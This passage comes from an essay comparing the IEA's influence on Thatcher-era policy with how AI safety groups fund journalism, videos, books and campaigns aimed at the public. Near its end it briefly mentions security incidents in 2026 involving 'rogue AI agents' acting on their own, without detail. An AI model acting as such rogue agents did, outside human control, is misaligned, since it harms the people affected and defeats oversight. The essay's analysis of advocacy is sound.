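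A later episode is more favourable to Seldon. In 1995 John Major's government adopted vouchers for nursery education, after the Centre for Policy Studies and the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank, had published pamphlets calling for a market in childcare. The state then provided far fewer nursery places than school places, so fewer officials and teachers had a system to defend. David Soskin, who wrote the Adam Smith Institute's pamphlet, ran a chain of private nurseries and joined Major's Policy Unit soon afterwards. The reform owed more to his appointment than to any change of mind among teachers and journalists. Labour abolished the scheme after it won the 1997 election.

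Steve Davies, the IEA's historian, writes that the institute's case for school vouchers had "no success whatsoever" and that Thatcher's government centralised education instead. This is slightly too harsh. The Education Reform Act of 1988 imposed a national curriculum, but it also made popular state schools accept more pupils and tied most of a school's budget to the number it enrolled. Funding therefore followed pupils, as Seldon wanted, though not into private schools. The voucher campaign may have helped to make that compromise thinkable.

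### Charging for welfare

Seldon cared about welfare more than any other subject. He argued that the state should stop providing most services free and instead give people cash or vouchers to buy them. He estimated that only about a third of government spending went on things that taxes had to pay for, such as defence. He also thought the public agreed with him. In April 1967 the IEA and the research company Mass-Observation asked people whether benefits should go to everyone or mainly to the needy, and 65% of those who answered chose the needy.

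The IEA had an interest in that result, and a single survey question is weak evidence of how people would vote on the future of the health service. But if the result was roughly right, it fits poorly with Hayek's theory. He expected policy to follow public opinion after a delay, yet opinion favoured the IEA's position in 1967 without much effect on policy. Davies finds that the institute's proposals had no influence on welfare policy, and that governments, if anything, moved in the opposite direction on welfare payments.

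Robinson and Davies, who both worked for the IEA, disagree about how much Tony Blair's reforms reflected the institute's ideas. Robinson wrote in 2005 that Blair's Labour government was tentatively introducing reforms Seldon had advocated almost forty years before. Davies wrote in 2019 that Blair's welfare reforms owed little to IEA thinking, and that people associated with the institute had criticised them. Both men could be describing the same policies. A hospital that competes for patients without charging them resembles Seldon's proposals on competition but not on payment.

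### Privatisation without a campaign

By contrast, Thatcher's governments privatised telephones, gas, airlines and much else without a sustained campaign by the IEA. A former insider, writing on the IEA's website, could not recall "a single word" from the institute on privatisation, the sale of council houses or the contracting out of public services. He exaggerated a little, since the IEA had published an early paper on private telephones.

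Davies thinks politicians often took the lead. They had already decided in principle to sell state industries, and went to the Adam Smith Institute and the Centre for Policy Studies for justifications and detailed proposals. Enoch Powell had included privatisation in a programme of tax and spending cuts as early as 1968.

Supplying the detail could still affect the result. Ben Jackson's *Intellectual Histories of Neoliberalism and their Limits* (2026), a chapter first published in 2021, describes how the government reserved shares for employees and small investors and sold council houses to tenants at large discounts. The Treasury often objected because other methods would have raised more money. Matthew Francis, whose research Jackson uses, traces these choices to a long discussion among Conservatives about property ownership and democracy.

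Jackson's clearest example is competitive tendering, in which councils had to let private firms bid for work such as refuse collection. In 1980 the Adam Smith Institute published a pamphlet on it by Michael Forsyth, a Westminster councillor who later became a Conservative MP. Thatcher's Policy Unit ordered 20,000 copies to send to Conservative councils. That order is unusually direct evidence of a think tank's influence, because it shows that the government thought the pamphlet useful. But the government sent it to councillors in its own party and did not use it to persuade the public.

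### Why some campaigns succeeded

According to Davies, the IEA's successful proposals began as little-known ideas, became recognised minority views, gained a party's support and finally became law. The failed proposals remained recognised minority views. Davies counts even getting that far as an achievement, much as Friedman valued keeping ideas available for a crisis.

Journalists explain part of the difference. Davies names Samuel Brittan, Andrew Alexander of the *Daily Mail* and Patrick Hutber of the *Sunday Telegraph* as influential supporters of the IEA's ideas on inflation and the unions. They gave those ideas a prominence that its other proposals never had, even though Brittan also supported some of the others. So the IEA could convert a journalist to a policy without getting much help from him. Rising prices and strikes gave columnists a reason to write about monetarism every week,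 while they had far fewer occasions to write about vouchers.

Vouchers also won over a comedy writer, the kind of convert Hayek valued and the IEA usually neglected. In his foreword to *Government Failure*, a collection on West's work, one of the writers of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* says that an episode of the series owed a great deal to West and that he found educational vouchers very attractive. In the 1988 episode, the fictional prime minister decides to let parents choose schools and to abolish the education department, until his civil servants frighten him out of it. Millions of viewers saw Seldon's theory of the voucher's defeat played as comedy, but the real policy did not revive.

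The more important difference was that ministers had an urgent problem that monetarism promised to solve. Davies writes that the IEA's proposals on money and unions filled a gap, since wage and price controls had failed and neither left nor right liked them. Many people complained about schools in the early 1980s, but a minister who did nothing about vouchers did not risk a run on the pound. Privatisation fits this explanation too, because the sales raised money for a government that wanted to borrow less. With so few cases, though, it is easy to find a factor that separates the successes from the failures, and anyone who already knows the outcomes can always describe the successful policies as more urgent.

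### Did journalists and teachers ever change sides?

Econlib's Alberto Mingardi estimates that most journalists and schoolteachers were still socialists under Thatcher, and that the movement had only gone from having no free-market journalists to having some. If he is right, British policy changed without the conversion of intellectuals that Hayek thought had to come first.

Mingardi gave no survey figures. The best-known evidence about academics is a vote at Oxford in January 1985, when the university's teachers refused Thatcher an honorary degree by 738 to 319. Many of them were protesting against cuts to research and education, so the vote is better evidence of their opinion of her government than of markets. Party loyalty would also be a poor measure of support for markets, since Peter Jay, who did so much for monetarism, supported Labour.

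There is better evidence that the general public was not converted. Jackson cites research by the political scientist Ivor Crewe, whose 1989 chapter on Thatcherism and public values was titled "The Crusade that Failed", and concludes that voters never widely accepted some of the central free-market beliefs. This is a serious problem for Hayek's fourth premise. In his account, socialism became the accepted view of a whole society, but market liberalism seems to have changed British policy while large parts of the public and the intellectual class still disliked it.

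A defender could say that the IEA only needed "the more active part" of the intellectuals. Maurice Cowling, a Cambridge historian who belonged to the movement, estimated in 1989 that about fifty people had made the intellectual case for the New Right in Britain. He thought they had given Conservatives "reserves of belief" to draw on when needed, but he did not claim that they had converted the country. This theory is more modest than Hayek's and fits the record better, but a donor who accepts it has little reason to pay for reaching schoolteachers and novelists.

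### Ideas, money and ministers

Richard Cockett's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1994) is still the standard history of the British free-market think tanks. It reconstructs their work from archives and interviews, and argues that a long intellectual campaign prepared the way for Thatcher. Ramsay, in *The liberal apocalypse*, called the book the most informative account of its subject but objected that Cockett had not tried to connect the ideas with economic forces. Ramsay thought economic liberalism revived because the City of London grew so quickly after 1970, though he admitted that such a link is hard to prove.

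Enoch Powell, who had campaigned for many of the same policies, also reviewed the book. In *The wheel spins, the pendulum swings* (1994), he compared the think tanks to the fly on the hub of a turning wheel who exclaims, "What a dust do I raise!" Public opinion had swung from collectivism to free markets between the 1930s and the 1970s, and in his view organisations like the IEA rose and fell with it. He thought that if any single event gave Thatcher the power to impose a liberal economy, it was the recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982.

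Powell knew the IEA well and shared many of its beliefs, so his scepticism carries more weight than an opponent's. But he also liked to think that he had reached his conclusions alone. His pendulum describes the change without explaining what caused it. The Falklands War may well have helped Thatcher keep power, but it cannot explain why she used that power to sell British Telecom. The victory was also not enough to get vouchers through the following year.

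Other historians accept that ideas mattered but stress the organisation and money behind them. Radhika Desai took the title of her 1994 article, "Second-Hand Dealers in Ideas", from Hayek and most of her theory from Gramsci. She had interviewed people at the Centre for Policy Studies in the 1980s, and according to Ramsay she gave it about twice as many pages as she gave the IEA. Philip Mirowski and Dieter Plehwe described a "neoliberal thought collective", a community of thinkers who developed their doctrine together through the Mont Pelerin Society and spread it through think tanks funded by businessmen.

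Jackson belongs broadly to this second group. In *Currents of Neo-Liberalism* (2016), he rejected the "naïve, idealist account" in which the free-marketeers won a battle of ideas, citing Cockett as an example. He argued that sympathetic businessmen and politicians had systematically sponsored those ideas. In *The Think Tank Archipelago*, he warned against believing the pioneers when they described themselves as marginal figures who succeeded by sheer force of argument, since an institute with a long list of corporate donors was hardly marginal.

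Money alone cannot explain the IEA's mixed record, because the same donors supported the institute during its failed campaign for school vouchers. But they may have cared more about some of its causes than others. A manufacturer could expect to gain much more from weaker unions and lower inflation than from competition between primary schools. If the donors and their friends lobbied for the policies that suited them, business interests would help explain which of the IEA's ideas succeeded, even though the IEA chose its subjects freely.

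Rollings, in *Organised business and the rise of neoliberalism*, found that some leading businessmen did more than donate money. In 1967 Paul Chambers, chairman of the chemical company ICI, and Arthur Shenfield, economic director of the Confederation of British Industry, set up the Industrial Policy Group. Its twenty or so members ran companies such as Shell, Unilever and Marks and Spencer. The group published ten reports before it closed in 1974. Shenfield blamed Britain's weakness on restrictive union practices, full-employment policy, high public spending and high taxes.

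Rollings shows from the records that Thatcher and the CBI were closer than historians usually suggest when they say she ignored the CBI as an ally of the old consensus. In November 1980 the CBI's director-general called for a "bare knuckle fight" over policies that were ruining manufacturers, and newspapers reported that Thatcher then reprimanded him at a meeting. But the CBI had asked for the meeting, and the minutes show that she listened to its leaders for the first 25 minutes.

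This evidence weakens the idea that think tanks had to bring free-market economics to a reluctant business class. But it also gives Hayek some support, because the industrialists hired two intellectuals to tell them what was wrong with the country. Shenfield and his successor as director of the group, John Jewkes, both became presidents of Hayek's Mont Pelerin Society.

A third group of historians and social scientists mainly credits politicians. Monica Prasad argued in *The Politics of Free Markets* (2006) that politicians changed direction first and intellectuals supplied the reasons. Richard Vinen thinks historians have paid too much attention to think tanks and too little to the ministers and civil servants who made the decisions. Andrew Denham and Mark Garnett are also sceptical about how much influence British think tanks have had. Privatisation is good evidence for this view. The defeat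 of vouchers also supports it, since many pamphlets, a convinced minister and a sympathetic prime minister were not enough to bring in a policy that the prime minister's own advisers thought would cause trouble.

Jackson replies that the sceptics consider only one kind of influence, in which a minister adopts a specific proposal. Ideas also supply the concepts that politicians use in argument. The Conservatives had good party reasons to want a cure for inflation that did not require a deal with the unions, but they could not have used monetarism if economists had not developed it and made it credible to officials and financial markets. Joseph's reading is another example. In the summer of 1974, while delivering the speeches that made his name as a free-marketeer, he wrote to Ralph Harris that he was "steeping myself in Hayek" and ashamed not to have read *The Constitution of Liberty* long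 before. By his own account he had been converted that April, so the book probably helped him explain a change of mind that had already begun.

Social and economic historians doubt that any of these elites mattered as much as they supposed. Jim Tomlinson attributes much of the upheaval of the 1980s to the decline of industrial employment, which happened in all rich countries. Florence Sutcliffe-Braithwaite and Jon Lawrence describe a decline of deference after the war, as people became less willing to be told what was good for them. Seldon had noticed this too, writing in 1966 that people whom shops treated "like lords and ladies" would not put up much longer with being supplicants at the local school. Twenty years later they still had no school vouchers, so the change in attitudes was not enough to produce the policy he thought it implied.

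Two books from 2012 complicate this account. Angus Burgin showed in *The Great Persuasion* that Friedman dropped much of the early market liberals' tolerance of government, so the doctrine that influenced the 1980s was not the one Hayek's society had set out to promote. In *Masters of the Universe*, Daniel Stedman Jones stressed that Labour had turned to monetarism first, and attributed much of what followed to luck and political opportunism.

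Davies goes furthest in denying that anybody planned the outcome. He calls many histories of neoliberalism "something of a paranoid fantasy", in which a few intellectuals design a new consensus and then install it. As an employee of the institute, he has a reason to reject that charge. But he also denies the institute much of the credit its supporters claim and lists its failures in detail, which makes him more believable than its admirers or the writers he criticises.

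### Thatcher's letter

Supporters of the IEA often rely on a letter Thatcher sent to Harris, Seldon and their colleague John Wood on 18 May 1979, two weeks after she took office. Moore, who is now researching the IEA's archive, quotes it to show the institute's importance. In the copy published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she wrote that it was "primarily your foundation work" that had allowed the Conservatives to rebuild the philosophy "upon which our Party succeeded in the past".

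The version on the IEA's website omits the last three words and has her thanking the institute for the philosophy "upon which our Party succeeded". Readers could easily think this refers to the election she had just won. In the original, she credited the IEA with helping to restore an older Conservative philosophy. She did not name a policy or say that the institute had changed the minds of journalists or voters.

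The occasion of the letter also matters, because she was replying to a telegram of congratulations from the three men, according to the archive's note in *Transition to power* (2010). New prime ministers write many such letters. She made a much larger claim to Antony Fisher, telling him that he had "created the climate of opinion which made our victory possible". Years later, in a television interview, she began the story with "Sir Keith and me".

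She meant at least some of it. She had already thanked Harris in January 1977, as leader of the opposition, in a letter headed *Conservatism* in the archive. She wrote that his work must at times have seemed like "bashing your head against a brick wall", and that political historians would judge him better. She made him a peer within weeks of taking office, and in June Harris (1979) thanked her for the "enormous compliment" to himself and everyone associated with the IEA. Her gratitude is well documented, but she had no special knowledge of why journalists, investors and voters had changed their minds, if they had. Four years after the letter, her government dropped the reform that the IEA's editorial director wanted most.

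### The problem of proof

Participants remember the past in light of how it turned out. Davies describes this as hindsight bias, the tendency to see events as more deliberate and inevitable than they were. A historian who knows that Thatcher won in 1979 will look for Thatcherism in the IEA's papers of the 1960s, and will notice the paper on private telephones but pass over the ones on public libraries. If Britain had introduced school vouchers and kept its industries in public ownership, the same papers would look like a farsighted campaign for school choice.

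Nobody can observe Britain in the 1970s without the IEA, but other countries offer a rough comparison. New Zealand had no institute like the IEA with anything close to thirty years of work behind it, yet its Labour government floated the currency, cut subsidies and began selling state companies after 1984. This suggests that Britain might have moved towards markets anyway. But New Zealand's officials had read many of the same economists and could by then watch what Thatcher was doing, so the two cases are not independent.

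Historians can support small claims about influence more easily than large ones. The order for 20,000 copies of Forsyth's pamphlet connects one text to a particular group of councillors, and Joseph's letter shows what he was reading and when. Such evidence can show that a think tank affected how a government carried out a policy or how a minister defended it. It cannot show that the IEA created a climate of opinion, because that would require knowing what thousands of people would have believed without encountering its work, even at second hand.

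## How AI safety groups have tried to reach journalists, writers and the public

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. For years, people in the field talked mainly to each other, to AI companies and to a few officials. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (about April 2026), they avoided the public partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they were worried about. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that presented their warnings, was one of the reasons OpenAI, now a leading AI company, was founded.

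Since then, donors have paid for reporters, video makers and campaigns aimed at the general public. Many of these donors publish their grants, so outsiders can learn much more about who funded this work than about who funded the IEA in its early years. The work's effects are much harder to establish.

### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, resembles the Institute for Humane Studies' programme for future journalists. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review* have taken fellows, and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* also lists *The Guardian*, Bloomberg and NBC News. Tarbell pays the salaries, and it raised its offer to most fellows from $60,000–$80,000 for the 2026 programme to $75,000–$120,000 for 2027–28.

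Public grant records in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* show that 11 funders gave the center $26.0 million between 2022 and September 2026. Manifund is a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provided 89% of the money. It manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%.

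In October 2026, Tarbell also began to fund newsrooms directly. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would give away $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, named the first recipients. A team at NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show that the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR, received $480,000. Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms but publishes a list of subjects it wants to support, including investigations of AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents and the effects of AI on jobs.

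### OpenAI's complaint

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC. The company objected that the story's author was a Tarbell fellow and that the story included one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. NBC quietly added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

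Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that his organisation never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the owner of *The Verge* told Tani that fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. OpenAI declined Tani's request for comment.

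NBC was right to add the note, but it left out the more important connection. The Future of Life Institute's recorded gift to Tarbell is $150,000, less than 1% of the total. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the rest, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Readers of a damaging story about OpenAI would probably want to know this too.

Crosson's reply addresses the charge that donors dictate stories but not the problem of selection, which was also the weakness in Hayek's claim that intellectuals escape their employers' control. Tarbell interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, so it can favour people who already take AI risks seriously and then leave their reporting alone. A newsroom short of money may also choose subjects from the list Tarbell will pay for.

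The fellows' work gives some reason for confidence, since Tani found that they had produced real scoops, written some stories favourable to AI, and criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by a group with a point of view, because public trust in the media was at a record low. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of that person's work. He asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

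The attacks continued in November 2026, when Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Follow The Money* objected to coverage of the chipmaker Nvidia by *Machine Gods* and Transformer. It described Transformer as Tarbell's in-house publication and quoted Transformer's ethics page, which names Coefficient Giving as the publication's primary funder. Transformer is therefore not a neutral observer of the AI safety movement, although its article on the movement is quite critical.

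Most of the available assessments of Tarbell's reporters come from its donors. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 grant, wrote that fellows who had interviewed him read the research first, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure that the field needed more money, because he never had trouble finding reporting on technology.

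These comments are about the quality of the articles and cannot show whether readers changed their minds. King and colleagues' experiment, which randomized when news outlets would publish, suggests a better test. If more newsrooms want fellows than Tarbell can supply, it could assign fellows by lottery and compare later coverage at the newsrooms that got one with coverage at those that didn't.

Other donors want different stories about AI. The Pulitzer Center, an American charity that funds journalism, gives each of its AI fellows up to $25,000. When it introduced nine new fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it complained that technology companies were "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It wants reporting on present harms and thinks warnings of extinction help the companies. A newsroom can take money from both sides of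 this argument. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, for example, has hosted Tarbell fellows and has a reporter among the Pulitzer Center's new fellows.

### What a minute of video costs

In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure how much attention donors get for their money. Austin Chen works at Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch, who made the estimates, distributes grants through it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

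Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Where a channel did not supply its own figures, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video. The other three terms are his judgements:

- Qa is the importance of the audience. A random member of the human population counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the American president might count as a billion.
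- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message. He set it at 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
- Qm is how far the evaluator agrees with the message. It runs from 1 for the message he most wants people to hear to −1 for its exact opposite.

He divided the result by each channel's cost, counting a market salary for unpaid workers and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that a dollar spent on promoting existing YouTube videos or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 unadjusted minutes. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

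The weights account for much of the gap between the channels and the advertisements. Miles's videos cost an estimated $1 million and attracted 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar, roughly four times the figure for advertising. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380 before any reduction for the message. He chose a high weight because nearly everyone he asked about AI safety video makers named Miles first, and a few said they had gone into the field partly because of him. But people who already know the field are likely to remember whoever started earliest. Rational Animations, a channel that has spent $4.4 million, got a weight of only 4.

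Subtracting income causes another problem. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, its score would have been five times higher with the same audience. Abramovitch acknowledged that channels with large revenues did not fit his formula well.

Some of the data were also wrong. One video maker replied that the estimate for his short videos should be 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18, because Chen and Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes and used three times the actual cost. He added that they had credited one podcast with all 17 million of its channel's views, when the podcast itself had about a million. He also thought they had overestimated how much of a long podcast people watch, since viewers of his most popular ones watched about 12%.

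Abramovitch called the work a first attempt and said it should not cause large shifts in funding. Chen had suggested running a programme for video makers at a venue called Mox. Mox nevertheless promoted such a programme using a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, and planned to pay 20 people to make videos full-time for three months. Another programme, the eight-week Frame Fellowship, trains people to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

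Viewing time is a reasonable first measure, because a video can only persuade people who watch it. But it does not measure whether viewers understood the video, agreed with it or remembered it. In the German experiments by Anand and colleagues, readers learned facts from a news story without changing their views on policy, and the same could easily happen with videos.

### MIRI turns to the public

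The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, had spent many years researching technical ways to keep advanced AI under control. In 2024 it announced that it would give priority to communications, policy and research on governance, because it had concluded that its best hope was to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge had the right skills for reaching the public. MIRI did hire communications specialists, but it remained small, and expected to spend $5.6 million that year, according to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update*.

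The largest of these efforts was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI", and invited volunteers to compete to design advertisements for it. About 5,000 people had ordered copies at one point in the months before publication on 16 September 2025, and the book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Making that list means that several thousand people bought the book within a week, a small audience by television standards but larger than the IEA's usual first printing.

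Reviewers within the field were divided. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier wrote that roughly the first two thirds of the book told a story its authors' circle had worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. Many more researchers had since begun working on AI safety, and plenty of them did not accept MIRI's view of the problem. This matters for the book's effect on journalists, because a reporter who asks a second expert about its claims may well hear that they are too strong.

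Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the disagreement over tone. People who want gradual reform think moderate language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Alexander noticed that each side believes its sincere view is also the better publicity. They could settle part of the disagreement by showing both kinds of message to randomly chosen readers, but this would miss any effect on relations with officials over several years.

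Film-makers Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell also took up the subject in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that appeared at the Sundance festival in January 2026. It was a professional production, not an AI safety group's campaign, so it fits Hayek's account of how ideas spread better than a book by MIRI's own leaders does.

Street protests have attracted few people. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where Soares gave a speech. The organisers wanted company heads to promise to pause development if everyone else did.

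John Sherman's case shows how an article can reach the public indirectly. Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs an organisation that warns ordinary people about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to lead its work with the public but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after recordings surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words. The centre then had to repair its reputation within the field.

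The danger includes violence as well as damage to reputations. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that decades of alarming messages about climate change had not led to much violence against oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is a fair point about averages, but just a few such attacks would badly damage the movement.

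### Officials and insiders

AI safety groups have also continued to approach governments directly. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators, and that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. A fellow in a senator's office can affect policy without any change in public opinion, much like the officials Hayek mentioned only in passing. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares discussed AI with Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

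The secrecy of some of this work has caused problems. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts in about 2024, the most common complaints about their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, added that outsiders could not easily tell people who wanted to prevent a disaster from people who wanted power, because both might behave the same way.

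Open letters put insiders' opinions on the public record. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", when it launched in July 2026. Employees may risk their careers by publicly criticising their industry's direction, so their signatures deserve more attention than the same number from outsiders. The number of signatures is evidence of what those employees believed, but not of whether the letter persuaded anyone else.

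### The companies' money

AI companies and their investors reach many of the same people and have more money to do it. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund it to support politicians who favour rapid AI development. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Even the lower figure is nearly three times what Tarbell received in almost five years.

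The AI industry is divided over regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulation. Because some of the political money supporting regulation also comes from an AI company, opponents can more easily present the whole argument as a contest between business rivals.

OpenAI has also supported journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a new two-year agreement with the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds local newsrooms. The charity planned to fund more newsrooms and give them wider access to ChatGPT's business products. In September OpenAI (2026) announced a further programme of tools and training for reporters and newsrooms, starting with two American journalism schools.

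OpenAI's grants help journalists use AI, while Tarbell's pay them to report on it. There is no sign that OpenAI asks for favourable stories in return, but a local editor who depends on the company's software and money might still hesitate to investigate it. Newsrooms that disclose Tarbell's support should therefore disclose OpenAI's too.

### Worry about AI and worry about extinction

Many Americans dislike AI, but mostly for different reasons than MIRI's. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had lower net favourability among voters than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, a group that tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Seismic had no obvious reason to want that result, which makes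 it more believable.

Both polls measure attitudes to AI, not how much AI matters to people when they vote. Someone can dislike AI intensely and still choose a candidate because of prices or health care. A politician deciding whether to act needs a poll in which people rank AI against those other issues. Disapproval also does not imply support for any particular law. A voter who opposes a data centre near a school may have no opinion about a worldwide halt to AI development.

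Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common worry that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. Readers still worried more about present harms. Participants read only briefly, so the experiment cannot show how a long campaign would affect people, but its results are consistent with Seismic's ranking.

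The commentator Anton Leicht raised the opposite worry with Transformer. He feared that a popular movement built on jobs, child safety and data centres would lose sight of extinction when laws were being written. A survey of readers cannot settle this, because it depends on how politicians bargain.

### Campaigns and the events of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a series of security incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gave the public a new reason to worry. This makes it harder to credit campaigns with changes in opinion after that date. AI was already unpopular in the Seismic and NBC polls, which came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have started the public's dislike of it.

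Campaigns do not clearly explain that dislike either. Most people have never read Yudkowsky. The fears that ranked highest in Seismic's poll were not the ones MIRI had emphasised, and existential risk should have ranked higher if MIRI's book had been the main cause. People had also used chatbots, heard about layoffs and seen companies build data centres near their homes.

The timing of changes in poll results after the incidents could help separate the influence of the incidents from that of campaigns. If pollsters had asked the same question every week, a sudden rise in the days after an incident would suggest that the incident caused it, especially if no campaign had begun at the same time. A slow rise over several months would be harder to attribute, because it might come from campaigns, repeated news reports, or people's own experience with AI.

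Even if public concern rose suddenly, people funded by donors could still have contributed to the rise, because most of the public learned of the incidents from journalists. Page and colleagues found that reported events changed opinion mainly through other people's interpretations of them, and Tarbell had listed incident reporting among its priorities. *Machine Gods*, a programme partly funded by Tarbell, began on 21 October 2026 with an episode on rogue AI agents, but its hosts would have had much less to discuss without the incidents.

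## What the theory advises AI safety communicators, and where the comparison breaks down

Hayek died in 1992 and wrote nothing about the dangers of AI, so any advice for AI safety groups drawn from his theory is an inference. Five recommendations follow fairly directly from the 1949 essay: persuading intermediaries before voters or officials, accepting a long delay before results, staying independent of industry and political parties, offering an attractive picture of the future, and winning the general argument before the detailed ones.

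Kerry Vaughan gave similar advice to effective altruists in his 2016 article *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the best ways of doing good, and supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research. Vaughan recommended rigorous scholarship, support for young thinkers and, with some caution, a Utopian vision. He took much of his history from Blundell and quoted Letwin's chain of events from Fisher to the Soviet collapse, so his account of the neoliberals' record was more flattering than most historians accept. But he warned that successful movements rewrite their histories and that the neoliberals had been lucky. One reader thought the growth of neoliberalism "resembles a Hayekian spontaneous order more than the execution of Hayek's central plan".

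### Intermediaries before voters

Hayek thought conservatives failed because they appealed directly to voters while socialists courted the intellectuals. By inference, an AI safety group should spend money on reaching journalists, teachers and novelists before it pays for election advertising or lobbyists.

The American elections of November 2026 fit this advice poorly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. William Lawrence, who also wants a pause in AI development, won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that more than two dozen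 House members from both parties then joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

These voters probably learned about rogue agents from journalists, as a defender of Hayek could point out, but people can find out for themselves that a company wants to build a data centre near their homes. The poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so it cannot show how many voters feared losing control of AI and how many feared higher electricity bills.

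Before the election, Transformer had urged AI safety groups to work with people who had such everyday complaints. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argued that Congress would legislate on AI anyway and that organised constituencies would shape the result. John Sherman, the former television producer, wanted "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. These surrogates would be closer to Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders than to Hayek's intellectuals, because they would rely on influence with their neighbours rather than access to a newspaper.

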